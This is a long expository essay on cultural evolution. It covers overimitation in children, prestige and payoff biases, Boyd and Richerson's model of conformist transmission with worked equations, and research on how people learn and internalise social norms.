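An experiment by Morgan, Suchow and Griffiths (2022), in *The experimental evolution of human culture*, gives some idea of how people behave without feedback. They recruited 4,800 people online, placed them in simulated populations lasting 40 generations, and asked them whether most of the dots in a display were blue or yellow. Some saw the dots for a second, and others saw earlier participants' choices instead. In some conditions, this second group could pay to see the dots as well. The correct colour switched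 every ten generations, and nobody learned whether an answer was right.

Participants decided when to check by looking at how much their predecessors agreed, which is a sensible substitute for noticing failure. But many people followed the majority so closely that average fitness still fell significantly whenever the environment changed.

### Do people copy every step?

In 2005 Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and three- and four-year-old children how to get a reward out of a box. The demonstrator first pushed a stick into a hole in the top, which did nothing, and then used it in a lower opening to reach the reward. When the box was opaque, both species tended to copy both steps. When it was transparent and they could see a barrier below the top hole, the chimpanzees mostly skipped the useless step, but the children mostly still copied it.

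Psychologists call this copying of visibly unnecessary steps overimitation. It does not fit neatly with the argument for exact copying, which supports copying a step whose effect you cannot see. The chimpanzees did that, but the children also copied a step that they could see was useless. A general habit of copying everything might still benefit children if they can rarely judge which steps matter and extra steps take little time, as in these experiments, where a useless step takes a few seconds.

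Mark Nielsen and Keyan Tomaselli reported in 2010 that children in Bushman communities in southern Africa overimitated about as much as children in an Australian city. In 2015, Richard Berl and Barry Hewlett found weaker overimitation among the Aka, who are hunter-gatherers in the Central African Republic. Most of the Aka children who got the reward left out the useless steps, while Aka adults usually copied them. The strength of overimitation therefore varies among children, and Aka people may acquire the habit as they grow up.

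People also copy useless actions outside the laboratory. Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016), in *Social Learning in the Real-World*, disguised a puzzle box as a public exhibit at Edinburgh Zoo. As a visitor approached, an accomplice posing as another visitor opened it using both useful and useless actions. Most children and most adults who watched copied every useless action, although they did not know they were in an experiment and nobody was teaching them.

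### Why they copy useless steps

Derek Lyons, Andrew Young and Frank Keil argued in 2007 that children copy useless steps because they automatically assume that whatever an adult deliberately does to an unfamiliar object helps to make it work. The researchers trained children to point out which of an adult's actions were silly. The children still copied useless actions on new puzzle boxes, even when the researchers told them to do only what was necessary. They copied much less when the useless action involved a separate object that did not touch the box.

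*Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children* offers some support for the idea that learners turn to others when their own efforts fail. Children copied a demonstrator more after they had failed at the task themselves. They also copied more when the demonstrator used the same tool for the useless and the useful steps, which makes it easier to believe that the useless steps have an effect too.

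Mistaken beliefs about causes cannot easily explain why overimitation increases with age, since older people should understand a simple box better. *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans* cites evidence that adults copy useless tool actions more faithfully than preschool children do. In *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014) tested 94 children aged five to eight with familiar objects, which left little to be confused about. The children still copied many unnecessary actions, and the older ones copied more.

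Another explanation is affiliation, meaning that people copy to get on with the demonstrator. The older children in Marsh and colleagues' study did copy a live demonstrator more than a video, but they also copied more when the demonstrator made no eye contact, which is hard to reconcile with a wish to please. Visitors at the zoo copied a stranger who was not trying to interact with them.

A third possibility is that people treat the demonstration as showing how one is supposed to do the task, whatever each step achieves. *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation* describes exact copying as a quick way to acquire conventions and rituals, which are difficult to work out alone. This would explain why adults copy exactly, and why a stranger's example is enough. It also fits Ben Kenward's 2012 finding that many children protest when a puppet omits a useless step.

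These explanations can all be partly right. Confusion about causes probably matters most with unfamiliar devices and young children, while learning a norm best explains why overimitation increases with age. If so, overimitation is weaker evidence than it first seemed for a special adaptation to technology whose workings are hard to see, because much of it may come from learning how people in one's group behave.

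### Copying the successful and the admired

Payoff-biased learning, or preferentially copying people who appear to be doing well, partly avoids the problem of opacity. A learner who copies her successful uncle's bow need not know which feature works, or even notice that her own version has failed. But this kind of learning helps little when harm is slow and hard to trace, as it is with small doses of cyanide.

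When success is hard to judge directly, learners may instead copy people whom others respect, which is called prestige-biased learning. Some Fijian women do this when they consult "wise women". Boyd and colleagues cite evidence that even infants in unfamiliar situations attend to knowledgeable adults rather than to their own mothers. *Dual Inheritance Theory* cites studies of how innovations spread, compiled by Everett Rogers, in which respected and well-connected local people strongly influenced what others adopted. These studies do not isolate the effect of prestige, because well-connected people are seen by more people and would have some extra influence even if everyone copied at random.

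Both biases also spread traits that have nothing to do with success. Suppose that ten of a village's hundred hunters are clearly the best, and that six of those ten happen to wear a feather, compared with nine of the other ninety. If every novice copies everything about one of the top ten, chosen at random, the share of feather wearers will rise from 15 to about 60 per cent in a generation. Feathers will then be no more common among good hunters than among bad ones, so payoff bias will stop spreading them. It will not remove them unless they make hunting noticeably worse. Advertisers exploit the same tendency when they use celebrities to sell products unrelated to their success. Boyd and colleagues give the example of the basketball player Michael Jordan advertising underwear.

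Prestige can do more damage if people also learn what to admire from those they admire. As more people come to value a harmful display, it brings more prestige and attracts more imitators, who may try to outdo the original display. Boyd and colleagues compare this to the runaway sexual selection that can produce extravagant ornaments in animals. They suggest this process may explain why people risk their lives to climb icy peaks or seek spiritual perfection in celibate seclusion.

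Payoff bias can also undermine a useful norm. In the public goods game, players who keep their tokens earn more than those who contribute, so learners who copy the highest earner in their group will learn to keep theirs.

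## How copying the majority stabilises norms

A player in a public goods game who tends to copy the majority may go on contributing if most of her group does, even when she would earn more by keeping her tokens. Boyd and Richerson proposed that people have this bias and that it can maintain a norm once it is common.

### Following the majority and exaggerating it

Conformist transmission means being more likely to copy the majority than someone who copies a person at random. Suppose that 70 per cent of villagers take off their shoes indoors. A newcomer who copies one villager at random has a 70 per cent chance of taking off hers. She will probably do what most people do, but she is not a conformist in this sense. A conformist's chance is higher than 70 per cent, and an anticonformist's is lower.

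The difference accumulates. If every newcomer copies someone at random, the share stays at about 70 per cent, apart from chance variation, but if newcomers are conformists, it rises towards 100 per cent.

Psychologists usually use "conformity" more broadly. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, a subject had to say which of three lines was as long as a reference line, after a group of accomplices had all given the same wrong answer. People working alone hardly ever made a mistake, but in the group about a third of the subjects' answers were wrong. When Asch let subjects write their answers privately, they went along with the group much less. Many had evidently been avoiding a public disagreement without changing their minds.

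Asch's subjects did not follow the majority disproportionately. When 15 accomplices faced one subject, about 94 per cent of the people in the room gave the wrong answer, so a conformist in Boyd and Richerson's sense would have given it more than 94 per cent of the time. Efferson, Lalive and colleagues (2007), in *Conformists and Mavericks*, plotted one of Asch's experiments this way and found that none of the results met the definition. They do not conclude that his subjects were anticonformists, because the subjects could see the right answer for themselves and the experiment therefore cannot isolate their response to the group.

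People may follow a majority because they take its behaviour as evidence or because they want its approval, a distinction similar to that between descriptive and injunctive norms. *Conformity in mate choice* (Nöbel, Jacquet and colleagues, 2022) traces the corresponding terms, informational and normative influence, to Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard. Boyd and Richerson's model applies to either motive, because it describes only how often people adopt a behaviour.

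### A learner who observes three people

Let *p* be the share of the population that holds a norm. Each learner observes three people chosen at random and either adopts the norm or does not. The strength of conformity, *D*, ranges from 0 for a learner who copies one of the three at random to 1 for a learner who always copies the majority.

| Norm holders among the three | Chance of observing this | Learner's chance of adopting the norm | The same if *D* = 0.3 |
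|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | *p*³ | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 3*p*²(1 − *p*) | 2/3 + *D*/3 | 77% |
| 1 | 3*p*(1 − *p*)² | 1/3 − *D*/3 | 23% |
| 0 | (1 − *p*)³ | 0 | 0% |

To get the new share, *p*′, multiply the second and third columns in each row and add the results:

*p*′ = *p*³ + *p*²(1 − *p*)(2 + *D*) + *p*(1 − *p*)²(1 − *D*)

The terms without *D* add up to *p*, since random copying leaves the share unchanged. The terms with *D* add up to *D*·*p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1), so

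*p*′ = *p* + *D*·*p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1)

The last factor is positive when more than half the population holds the norm and negative when less than half does. With *D* = 0.3, a share of 0.60 rises to 0.614 after one round of learning, while a share of 0.40 falls to 0.386. After 13 rounds, the first share has passed 0.90 and the second has dropped below 0.10. A population split exactly in half would stay that way, but any chance departure from an even split would grow.

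### What happens to a costly norm

Now suppose that following the norm has a small cost, as contributing to a common pot does. Learners who pay attention to success are then slightly less likely to copy people who follow it. If this preference has strength *s*, it lowers the norm's share by about *s*·*p*(1 − *p*) in each round. Together with conformity, the change in one round is

*p*(1 − *p*)[*D*(2*p* − 1) − *s*]

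The norm spreads only if the expression in square brackets is positive, which requires *p* to be greater than (1 + *s*/*D*)/2. With *D* = 0.3 and *s* = 0.06, the threshold is 60 per cent.

| Share that holds the norm | After one round, no cost | After one round, *s* = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.8% | 7.3% |
| 40% | 38.6% | 37.1% |
| 55% | 55.7% | 54.3% |
| 60% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| 70% | 72.5% | 71.3% |
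| 90% | 92.2% | 91.6% |

Once more than 60 per cent of people hold the norm, conformity maintains it even though those who break it do better. The same bias keeps out improvements. A new practice that is better than the old one by the same 0.06 disappears if fewer than 40 per cent of people have adopted it. A practice can spread from a single user only if its advantage is larger than *D*.

The threshold partly answers the historical question that Bicchieri's analysis left open. If two groups have the same costs and psychology, but 55 per cent of members contribute at first in one and 65 per cent in the other, the first can end with nobody contributing and the second with everybody contributing. The model doesn't explain how a costly norm first gets past 60 per cent, though luck might be enough in a small group.

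The disadvantage of following the norm must also be small. If *s* is as large as *D*, conformity cannot protect the norm, however many people follow it. This is why theorists often combine conformity with punishment, which reduces the advantage of breaking the norm.

### When it pays to conform

Suppose someone moves to a valley where 70 per cent of farmers plant the crop that grows best there. If she copies one farmer at random, she has a 70 per cent chance of planting the right crop. If she looks at three farmers and does what most of them do, her chance is 78 per cent, and with five farmers it is 84 per cent. Following the majority makes her less likely to copy an individual's mistake.

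Then the climate changes, and another crop, which only 10 per cent of farmers plant, becomes the best. Someone who copies a farmer at random now has a 10 per cent chance of planting it, but someone who copies the majority of three random farmers has a chance of less than 3 per cent. As Efferson and colleagues emphasise, conformity exaggerates whatever tendency the population already has. It therefore helps only when something else is making the better choice more common.

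A larger crowd is a better guide only if its members have judged independently. Nöbel and colleagues describe a well-known example from economics, in which a diner chooses between a crowded restaurant and an empty one next door. The crowd suggests good food, but the first few customers may have guessed wrongly. If everyone after them simply followed, two hundred diners are hardly better evidence than the first two or three.

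Whether natural selection favours conformity similarly depends on how the environment varies. Henrich and Boyd (1998), in *The Evolution of Conformist Transmission and the Emergence of Between-Group Differences*, extended an earlier model, in which environments differ from place to place, by letting them also change over time. They found that selection favours conformity under a wide range of conditions, wider than the range that favours relying heavily on social learning. Migrants benefit most, because what most locals do is usually a good guide to local conditions.

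Later models are less favourable to conformity when change is frequent. *Norm reinforcement, not conformity or environmental factors* (Manning, Thompson and Morgan, 2024) describes a model by Hal Whitehead and Peter Richerson in which conformity can evolve to any strength. It becomes stronger during long stable periods, when following the majority is safe. When the environment then changes, hardly anyone adopts a rare new behaviour, and populations tend to go extinct. Manning and colleagues conclude from such models that selection should favour only moderate conformity, which personal experience can often override.

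Conformity can also mislead someone whose needs differ from other people's. A left-handed child who holds scissors the way most people do will cut badly. In *The Evolution of Facultative Conformity Based on Similarity*, Efferson, Lalive and colleagues (2016) modelled learners who can perceive how similar they are to the people they observe. Under some conditions, learners evolved to adjust how much they conform based on this similarity.

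When learners observe three models and *D* is negative, meaning that they are anticonformist, the population moves steadily towards an even split. Denton, Ram and colleagues (2020) showed in *Cultural evolution of conformity and anticonformity* that with more than three models, strong anticonformity can produce endless cycles or even chaos. In a cycle, for example, most learners avoid a popular style of dress, so it becomes rare, and most of the next learners then adopt it. The researchers also found that conformity does not always preserve differences between groups when people migrate, although others had often claimed that it does.

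The effect of conformity on cooperation depends on whether cooperation is already common. In *Effects of Conformism on the Cultural Evolution of Social Behaviour*, Molleman, Pen and Weissing (2013) modelled groups whose members learned partly by copying the successful and partly by copying the majority. Enough conformity made cooperation stable once most of a group cooperated, consistent with the threshold above. The researchers then divided 1,000 simulated people, only one of whom cooperated, into between 10 and 200 groups, and let people occasionally copy someone from a more successful group.

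Molleman and colleagues found that cooperation spread from a lone cooperator to everyone more easily when people spent a proportion of their learning copying at random than when they spent the same proportion copying the majority. This held across the whole range they examined, because a lone cooperator in a group of defectors is in the minority as well as poorer. They made this comparison because conformity had at first seemed to help cooperation spread. In their model, people who copy the majority more also copy the successful less, which by itself helps cooperators, who earn less than their neighbours. The result depends on cooperation having to enter each new group through one person. The researchers note that conformity can have the opposite effect if whole groups replace one another.

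### Experiments on conformist bias

To measure conformity as Boyd and Richerson define it, researchers need to know exactly what each learner observed. Efferson and colleagues asked 70 students in Zürich to choose repeatedly between two "technologies", red and blue. Payoffs varied randomly, but one colour yielded about 38 points on average and the other about 30. Students played six blocks of 25 rounds, and the experimenters picked the better colour at random for each block.

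Thirty of the students, in groups of five, saw what they earned after each choice. The other 40 never saw their earnings during the experiment and knew only how many members of one of these groups had chosen each colour in that round. This was useful because the share of the group who chose the better colour rose by about 30 percentage points over a block.

Afterwards, 28 of the 40 said they had tended to follow the majority. Their choices fitted the model well, with an estimated *D* of 0.38. When three of the five had chosen red, the fitted model gives them a 75 per cent chance of choosing red, compared with 60 per cent for someone copying at random. They departed from the model mainly by sometimes choosing the other colour when all five agreed. If people do the same outside the laboratory, conformity would make a group nearly, but not completely, uniform.

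The remaining 12, whom Efferson and colleagues call "mavericks", mostly ignored what the five had chosen. Their estimated *D* of −0.48 seems to indicate anticonformity, but the model fitted them badly. Students who followed the majority more strongly earned more, but following it was never harmful on average in this experiment, so the results cannot show whether the conformists recognised a good strategy or would have followed any majority.

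Other experiments examined what makes people more likely to copy. In *The evolutionary basis of human social learning*, Morgan, Rendell and colleagues (2012) used several computer tasks to test nine hypotheses from theoretical models. Subjects' use of social information depended on how many people they observed, how far those people agreed, how difficult the task was and how confident the subjects were in their own answers. People who adjust in this way do not follow a fixed rule with a single value of *D*.

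In 2016 Michael Muthukrishna, Thomas Morgan and Joseph Henrich reported that conformist bias was also stronger when people had more options. This makes sense if people treat popularity as evidence. With ten options, chance alone would give each about 10 per cent of the choices, so one that attracts 30 per cent stands out even though most people choose something else. Experiments with two options may therefore underestimate how strongly people conform in everyday life.

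Studies of children have less consistent results. Manning and colleagues cite one in which three- and four-year-olds were anticonformists unless everyone they observed agreed, while seven-year-olds conformed strongly. They cite another in which the tendency to conform also grew with age but was not significant until the early teens.

Kimmo Eriksson and Julie Coultas challenged this idea in 2009. They pointed out that an established theory in social psychology, Bibb Latané's theory of social impact, predicts the opposite bias, because each additional person adds less influence than the one before. If influence grew with the square root of a group's size, nine people would have only three times as much influence as one. A learner choosing between them would then side with the nine 75 per cent of the time, although they make up 90 per cent of the people she observes. Eriksson and Coultas tested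 the two predictions in an experiment, and their results favoured anticonformity.

A study in a more natural setting also found no conformist bias. Claidière, Bowler and Whiten (2012), in *Evidence for Weak or Linear Conformity but Not for Hyper-Conformity*, studied zoo visitors who could write or draw on cards, and varied which kind of card was on display. The displays influenced visitors, but not disproportionately. Visitors also slightly preferred writing. The researchers calculated that, if each display used cards made during the previous one, the share of written cards would gradually rise to about 80 per cent, even if the first display had only drawings.

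A group can therefore become fairly uniform without conformist transmission. But a preference that everyone shares would push every group in the same direction, so it cannot explain why neighbouring groups settle on different norms. Conformity could explain the differences, because it amplifies whatever is common in each group.

### Inferring conformity from adoption curves

Outside the laboratory, researchers often look for conformity by plotting the chance that people adopt a behaviour against the share of the population that already has it. Random copying produces a straight line, while conformity produces an S-shaped curve that lies below the line when the behaviour is rare and above it when it is common.

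In *Conformity cannot be identified based on population-level signatures*, Acerbi, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2016) asked whether other ways of learning could produce the same curve. They simulated populations of 100 individuals who copied one another according to various rules. Of the eight rules without a conformist bias, two produced data that fitted an S-shaped curve better than a straight line.

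Under one of these rules, everyone copied from the same five individuals. Five people can easily agree by chance while the rest of the population is still divided. If all five follow a custom that 70 per cent of the village follows, each learner will adopt it and look like a strong conformist, although she has only copied one respected person. Under the other rule, everyone had a preference for one of the two behaviours.

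Smaldino, Aplin and Farine (2018), in *Sigmoidal Acquisition Curves Are Good Indicators of Conformist Transmission*, replied that the second result was an artefact. Acerbi and colleagues had started every simulation with an even split between two behaviours. Whichever behaviour people preferred then nearly always became more common, so the data for a behaviour at shares above half came from simulations in which people preferred it, and the data for shares below half came from simulations in which they preferred the alternative. Each set of simulations gave a straight line, but the two lines had different slopes, and pooling the data produced something like an S. The curve disappeared when Smaldino and colleagues varied the starting shares.

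They accepted that copying from a few individuals can produce an S-shaped curve, but only when five or fewer are copied in a population of 100 or fewer. They thought researchers would notice such influential individuals. Lucy Aplin, who was among those making this argument, had led a study in which such a curve was evidence that wild great tits conform when they learn which way to slide a door to get food.

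Smaldino and colleagues are right about the artefact, but the remaining exception may matter for human norms, because many communities are small and a few people in them can have great influence. A researcher who had only the adoption curve for food taboos in the Fijian villages could easily mistake deference to a wise woman for conformity. Smaldino and colleagues call such a curve "a somewhat crude tool" for studying how individuals learn.

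Animals can also appear to conform without learning from one another. Dubois (2026), in *The illusion of conformity*, simulated groups in which each member adjusted its own behaviour by trial and error, and predators were more likely to attack any animal that stood out. On average, 28 per cent of the groups converged on their own initial average behaviour, as they might have done if the animals had been copying the group. People who each learn separately that being eccentric harms them could become alike in the same way.

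Experiments avoid most of these problems because the researcher controls what each subject sees. Acerbi and colleagues accept that the experiments by Efferson, Morgan, Muthukrishna and their colleagues show a real conformist bias, but object that the subjects were told at once how many people had chosen each option and often had little other information. A villager has to remember whom she has seen doing what, and she usually knows something about how competent those people are. In other studies, children did not copy the majority when they had reason to think that a minority knew more, or when the minority's option was plainly better.

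Many people follow majorities disproportionately when all they know is how many others chose each option. It is much less certain that they do so often enough in ordinary life to keep norms in place.

### Norms that are a matter of degree

Boyd and Richerson's recursion applies to norms that people either hold or don't, but many norms concern an amount, such as how much to contribute or how long to mourn. Some models treat conformity in these cases as a preference for the average. Suppose half the people in a village give nothing to the common pot and the other half give ten tokens each. A learner who copies the average will give five, although nobody else does.

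*Conformity to popular, not average, opinions* (Denton, Feldman and Johannemann, 2026) argues that conformists prefer values where many people cluster. On this account, the learner in this village would give either nothing or ten. Under many conditions, the paper's model fitted data on human decisions better than averaging did. An earlier paper, *Conformity to continuous and discrete ordered traits* (Heinrich Mora, Denton and colleagues, 2025), found that when a value's popularity depends on how close it is to other people's values, a population need not gather around its original average. This kind of conformity could therefore preserve division within a group as well as agreement.

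A shared preference can gradually change a norm of this kind, however strongly people agree on it at first. In Manning and colleagues' model, each learner combines what she observes with a bias that everyone shares. Suppose a group contributes eight tokens on average, but everyone has a bias towards two, with a weight of 10 per cent. The average falls to 7.4 after one round and to about 2.7 after twenty. Conformity reduces the differences between members but does not bring the average back up.

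This model assumes that people conform to the average, an assumption that Denton and her co-authors reject. But Manning and colleagues obtained similar results for norms that people either hold or do not hold. In their model, a shared bias against the norm works much like the cost *s*, and conformity must be strong to resist it. If conformity is as moderate as they expect, it cannot by itself explain why groups keep different and arbitrary customs for generations. In their model, such customs last when group members reward those who follow them, punish those who do not, or find it easier to deal with one another by following them. People who follow the customs then do better, so those who copy the successful adopt the customs too.

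## How people learn norms and come to hold them as their own

People who copy the successful or the majority may follow a norm as a result, but copying alone does not explain why they feel guilty after breaking it in secret, or angry when a stranger breaks it. Many researchers explain these reactions by proposing that humans have a norm psychology, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's term for the mechanisms by which individuals learn, comply with and enforce norms.

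A girl visiting a house where everyone leaves their shoes at the door can copy the others without thinking any more about it. To learn the norm, she has to recognise that there is a rule and work out whether it covers guests, slippers and other people's houses. She also has to adopt it, so that she takes her shoes off even when she is in a hurry, feels bad if she forgets, and objects when her brother walks in wearing boots.

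### An inherited mechanism for norms

In 2006 Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich proposed that people are born with two mechanisms for learning norms and coming to hold them as their own. An acquisition mechanism detects cues that a norm exists and infers what it requires. An execution mechanism stores the rule and motivates the person to follow it and, through emotions such as anger and disgust, to punish those who break it. A partly separate system handles conscious reasoning about norms. According to *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (Heyes 2023), most researchers who think norm psychology is innate still work within this framework.

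Sripada and Stich argued that people inherit psychological mechanisms for learning norms, citing four kinds of evidence. Every society has norms. Norms govern matters that affect survival and reproduction, such as food, sex and status. Children follow and enforce norms early, without anyone teaching them to punish. People also comply when they have nothing to gain, for example by tipping in a restaurant they will never visit again. Sripada and Stich left open whether any particular norm is innate, because norms vary so much between societies.

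Maciej Chudek and Joseph Henrich gave an evolutionary account of how people learn and adopt norms in 2011. Once groups enforced standards of behaviour that members learned from one another, people who were slow to learn those standards or reluctant to follow them did worse. Natural selection then favoured genes that made people quicker to learn the standards and more willing to follow them. Kido and Takezawa (2024), in *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity*, write that this mattered for cooperation because people who readily take on their group's norms will take on altruistic ones too.

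### Children who correct a puppet

In an experiment that Hannes Rakoczy and colleagues reported in 2008, an adult showed young children how to play an invented game, and a puppet then played it differently. Three-year-olds objected, although the puppet had harmed nobody. In studies of this kind they say things like "No, it does not go like this!" Marco Schmidt and colleagues later found that three-year-olds protest even after seeing the adult perform the action only once, and that some children intervene at 18 months, for instance by moving the object to where the adult had put it. In 2012 Schmidt, Rakoczy and Michael Tomasello reported that young children's protests also depend on whether the offender belongs to their own group, which suggests that they have some idea of who a norm applies to.

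The obvious interpretation is that children infer a rule and then enforce it, but Heyes offers a simpler one. Unexpected events are unpleasant, and the puppet has just done something unexpected. By this age, children have also learned that words such as "no", "stop" and "must" tend to make other people change what they are doing. Heyes points out that one action by one adult is very poor evidence of a norm, so a mechanism for detecting norms should not respond to it. One could reply that a child who treats most adult demonstrations as rules will seldom be badly wrong. Surprise alone also doesn't easily explain the effect of group membership, unless children expect members of their own group to behave alike.

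Heyes suggests two experiments that could decide between the interpretations. Researchers could make the puppet's action as familiar to the children as the adult's, or reward the children beforehand for doing the opposite of what an adult does. If surprise and expected rewards cause the protests, children should protest less in the first experiment and object to the adult's own action in the second. If children are enforcing a rule, neither change should make much difference.

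### When children begin to follow costly norms

In *Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development*, House, Kanngiesser and colleagues (2019) studied a norm that requires people to give something up, which children don't have to do when they correct a puppet. They tested 255 adults and 833 children aged 4 to 17 in eight societies, including city dwellers in Berlin, Phoenix, Pune and La Plata, Shuar horticulturalists in Ecuador and Hadza foragers in Tanzania. Each person chose whether to keep two rewards or give one of them to an absent, anonymous peer.

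Before choosing, everyone watched a short video of a local adult talking about the two options. All the adults, and some of the children, heard a neutral message that both options were fine. In six of the societies, other children heard either that sharing was right and keeping both was wrong, or the reverse. The table converts the estimated effects into odds and shows what they would mean for children who shared 30 per cent of the time after the neutral message.

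| Message | Odds of sharing, relative to neutral | 95% interval | Children who share (example) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are fine | 1 | – | 30% |
| Sharing is right | 4.3 | 2.9 to 6.4 | 65% |
| Keeping both is right | 0.37 | 0.23 to 0.59 | 14% |

These are large effects for one short video. The generous message began to make a reliable difference at about age six to eight in four societies, and by age four in Berlin and Phoenix. Children who heard the neutral message chose more like the adults of their own society as they grew older, and the resemblance became reliable at around age ten. House and colleagues conclude that children everywhere become more responsive to norms in middle childhood, and that this is why societies' habits of sharing diverge at that age.

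The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the evidence that the messages worked. A statistical model in which the messages had the same effect at every age fitted the data almost as well as one in which the effect changed with age. The claim that children develop similarly everywhere rests on another comparison. Letting each society have its own pattern made the fit worse, but by only slightly more than the standard error of the difference. Older children in Pune and on the island of Tanna also shared less than the adults there. House and colleagues suggest that the youngest children in Berlin and Phoenix may simply have done what they thought the adult wanted.

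In seven of the societies, the researchers also asked adults which message was more correct. Adults shared more if they judged the generous message more correct themselves, and also if more people in their society did. The second result suggests that people respond to a shared norm and not only to their own convictions. But that estimate is imprecise (a coefficient of 0.46, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.93), and the seven societies differ in many ways besides their norms. Some adults may also have been justifying their choice, since they gave their opinion after making it.

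A companion study, *Social norms and cultural diversity in the development of third-party punishment* (2020), found that children begin to enforce norms at a similar age. The 603 children in the study, aged 4 to 14 and from six societies, began to punish selfishness towards others in middle childhood.

### How a norm becomes a motive

To internalise a norm is to come to follow it for its own sake, without expecting reward or punishment, and to keep to it even when others do not. *How we learn social norms* proposes three ways people might store such a norm: as one of their values, as a belief about what most people do, or as a default they fall back on when unsure. These would lead to different behaviour. Someone who follows a norm because she thinks most people do would be expected to stop if she learned otherwise, while someone who values the norm would be expected to continue.

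Theorists represent internalisation with a utility function, a formula for how much a person wants each outcome. In its simplest form,

*U* = material payoff + *w* × compliance

where compliance is 1 if she follows the norm and 0 if she breaks it, and *w* is the weight she gives it. In the earlier public goods game, contributing ten tokens always leaves a player five tokens worse off than keeping them. If *w* is 6, she will contribute anyway, whatever the others do and whether or not anyone is watching. The goodwill that made contributing worthwhile in Bicchieri's version of the game depends on other people, but *w* does not.

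A model by Sergey Gavrilets, described in *Modelling social norms*, separates a person's own standards from her concern about disapproval. Let *x* be what she gives, *y* what she thinks is right and *z* what she believes others think is right. Without the model's further terms for conformity and authority, her utility is

*U* = material payoff − ½*A*(*x* − *y*)² − ½*B*(*x* − *z*)²

where *A* is the strength of her conscience and *B* that of her concern about disapproval. In the public goods game, each token she gives costs her half a token overall. If *A* and *B* are both 0.5, and she thinks 4 tokens are right but believes that others expect 8, she will give 5.5 when they are watching and 3 when they are not.

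In the same model, people also adjust their opinions to match their actions. Suppose a person's idea of the right amount to give moves a tenth of the way towards what she gives in each round, while the others always watch and still expect 8 tokens. After about 14 rounds, she will think 5.5 tokens is right, and in the long run her view will approach 7. If the others then stopped watching, she would give 6 tokens instead of the original 3. She first followed the norm largely to avoid disapproval, but by then she would follow it mostly because she agrees with it.

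### When selection favours internalising a norm

In the public goods game, a player who has internalised the norm of contributing gets satisfaction from doing the right thing, but natural selection acts only on the tokens she ends up with. Internalising the norm therefore puts her at a disadvantage within her group, though it benefits the group as a whole, and it can spread only if something makes up for the individual's loss.

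*Collective action and the evolution of social norm internalization* (Gavrilets and Richerson, 2017) models how the capacity to internalise norms evolves. Individuals in the models could contribute to a collective action, and could also punish those who did not. The capacity evolved most readily when the norm strongly encouraged punishment. According to *Polarize, Catalyze, Stabilize* (Odouard, Smirnova and Edelman, 2021), part of the reason is that internalisers contribute without being made to, so their group does not have to punish them.

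In the public goods game, the outcome depends on which behaviour people internalise. If two of the four players feel bound to contribute and the other two care only about payoffs, the first two earn 10 each and the others 20. If the first two instead feel bound to punish, and each take a fine of 6 from any player who keeps her tokens, then keeping them gains a player 5 but loses her at least 6. All four therefore contribute and earn 20. A commitment to punish costs little once it works, because nobody is left to fine, whereas players committed to contributing lose out for as long as others exploit them.

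Kido and Takezawa tested a wider range of norms in simulated groups of 16. Each individual inherited two weights, both of which started close to zero. One was for an injunctive norm, which gave fixed values to contributing and punishing, and the other was for conforming to what other members did. More cooperative groups were more likely to leave copies of themselves, while individuals with higher payoffs left more offspring within their group. Half of each group moved elsewhere each generation.

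When the norm valued contributing and punishing equally, at 0.5 each, cooperation evolved reliably. When the researchers raised the value of contributing to 1 and left punishing at 0.5, only about 3 per cent of individuals cooperated, probably because free riders exploited those who had internalised the norm. Even where cooperation succeeded, not everyone internalised the norm. The population split into committed punishers and selfish individuals who cooperated to avoid punishment.

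The weight on conformity never rose far from zero in these simulations. But people may have evolved to conform for other reasons, such as learning what to eat in an unfamiliar place. Biologists use the term exaptation for a trait that evolved for one purpose and later served another, as feathers that kept animals warm later helped them fly. When Kido and Takezawa started with an average weight on conformity of 0.3, cooperation evolved under many more norms. With values of 1 for contributing and 0.5 for punishing, cooperation now exceeded 70 per cent.

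In a typical run, conformity first made some groups cooperative with hardly any punishment. Over roughly two thousand generations, punishment took over and the tendency to conform largely disappeared. Conformity had helped cooperation get started by creating differences between groups that selection could act on.

This result depends on people conforming even when it clearly leaves them worse off, which Odouard and colleagues doubt they would do. A tendency to copy others because they may know better should help people choose between options of uncertain value, but anyone can see the disadvantages of going to war or of not stealing. In Odouard and colleagues' own simulations, conformity has no outside benefit and half of all actions go unobserved, so punishment cannot deter everyone. Internalisers, who follow their group's majority even when it leaves them worse off, never made up more than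 about a third of the population on average. They raised cooperation most when they were only about a tenth of the population, mainly by changing how the others behaved.

Kido and Takezawa's result also depends on their assumption that young individuals begin with random behaviour. When children instead began with their parents' behaviour, conformity kept groups uncooperative once defection had become common. In all their simulations, the injunctive norm was fixed and never favoured selfishness, so we cannot tell from them whether people would evolve to internalise norms in a world where some norms are harmful.

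### Could people learn their norm psychology?

These models do not show that people inherit a special mechanism for norms. Kido and Takezawa assume that the weights are genetic, and *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* points out that Gavrilets and Richerson assume an ability to learn norms by reinforcement. Reinforcement makes an action more likely after a reward and less likely after a punishment, and many animals learn this way.

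Heyes argues that norm psychology starts with such general processes and that children learn the rest from other people. On her account, a small child shares toys because sharing has brought smiles and hugs. With repetition, sharing itself becomes pleasant, so the child keeps doing it even when nobody smiles. This already meets part of the definition of internalisation, although the child has no rule in mind. Later, by talking with adults and other children, the child learns to think about what others expect, to describe actions as allowed or forbidden, and to recognise a vague bad feeling as guilt.

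Heyes calls this learned way of thinking a cognitive gadget and compares it to reading, which is important and complex but far too recent for humans to have evolved genes for it. The comparison weakens Sripada and Stich's case because it shows that an ability can be important without being innate. Norms could be universal because all societies face similar problems. Children who behave normatively at three could have learned to do so, since they have had three years of hearing adults praise and scold.

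She also cites evidence that people do not keep norms separate from other regularities, although they would be expected to if a dedicated mechanism handled norms. Children aged 4 to 13 who learned that a group commonly listened to one kind of music disapproved of a member who listened to another, with comments such as "that's not allowed". In 30 European countries, adults tended to consider questionable behaviour, such as paying cash to avoid tax, more justifiable if they thought it was common. But this evidence does not rule out an inherited mechanism, which might well use frequency as a clue to what a group approves of.

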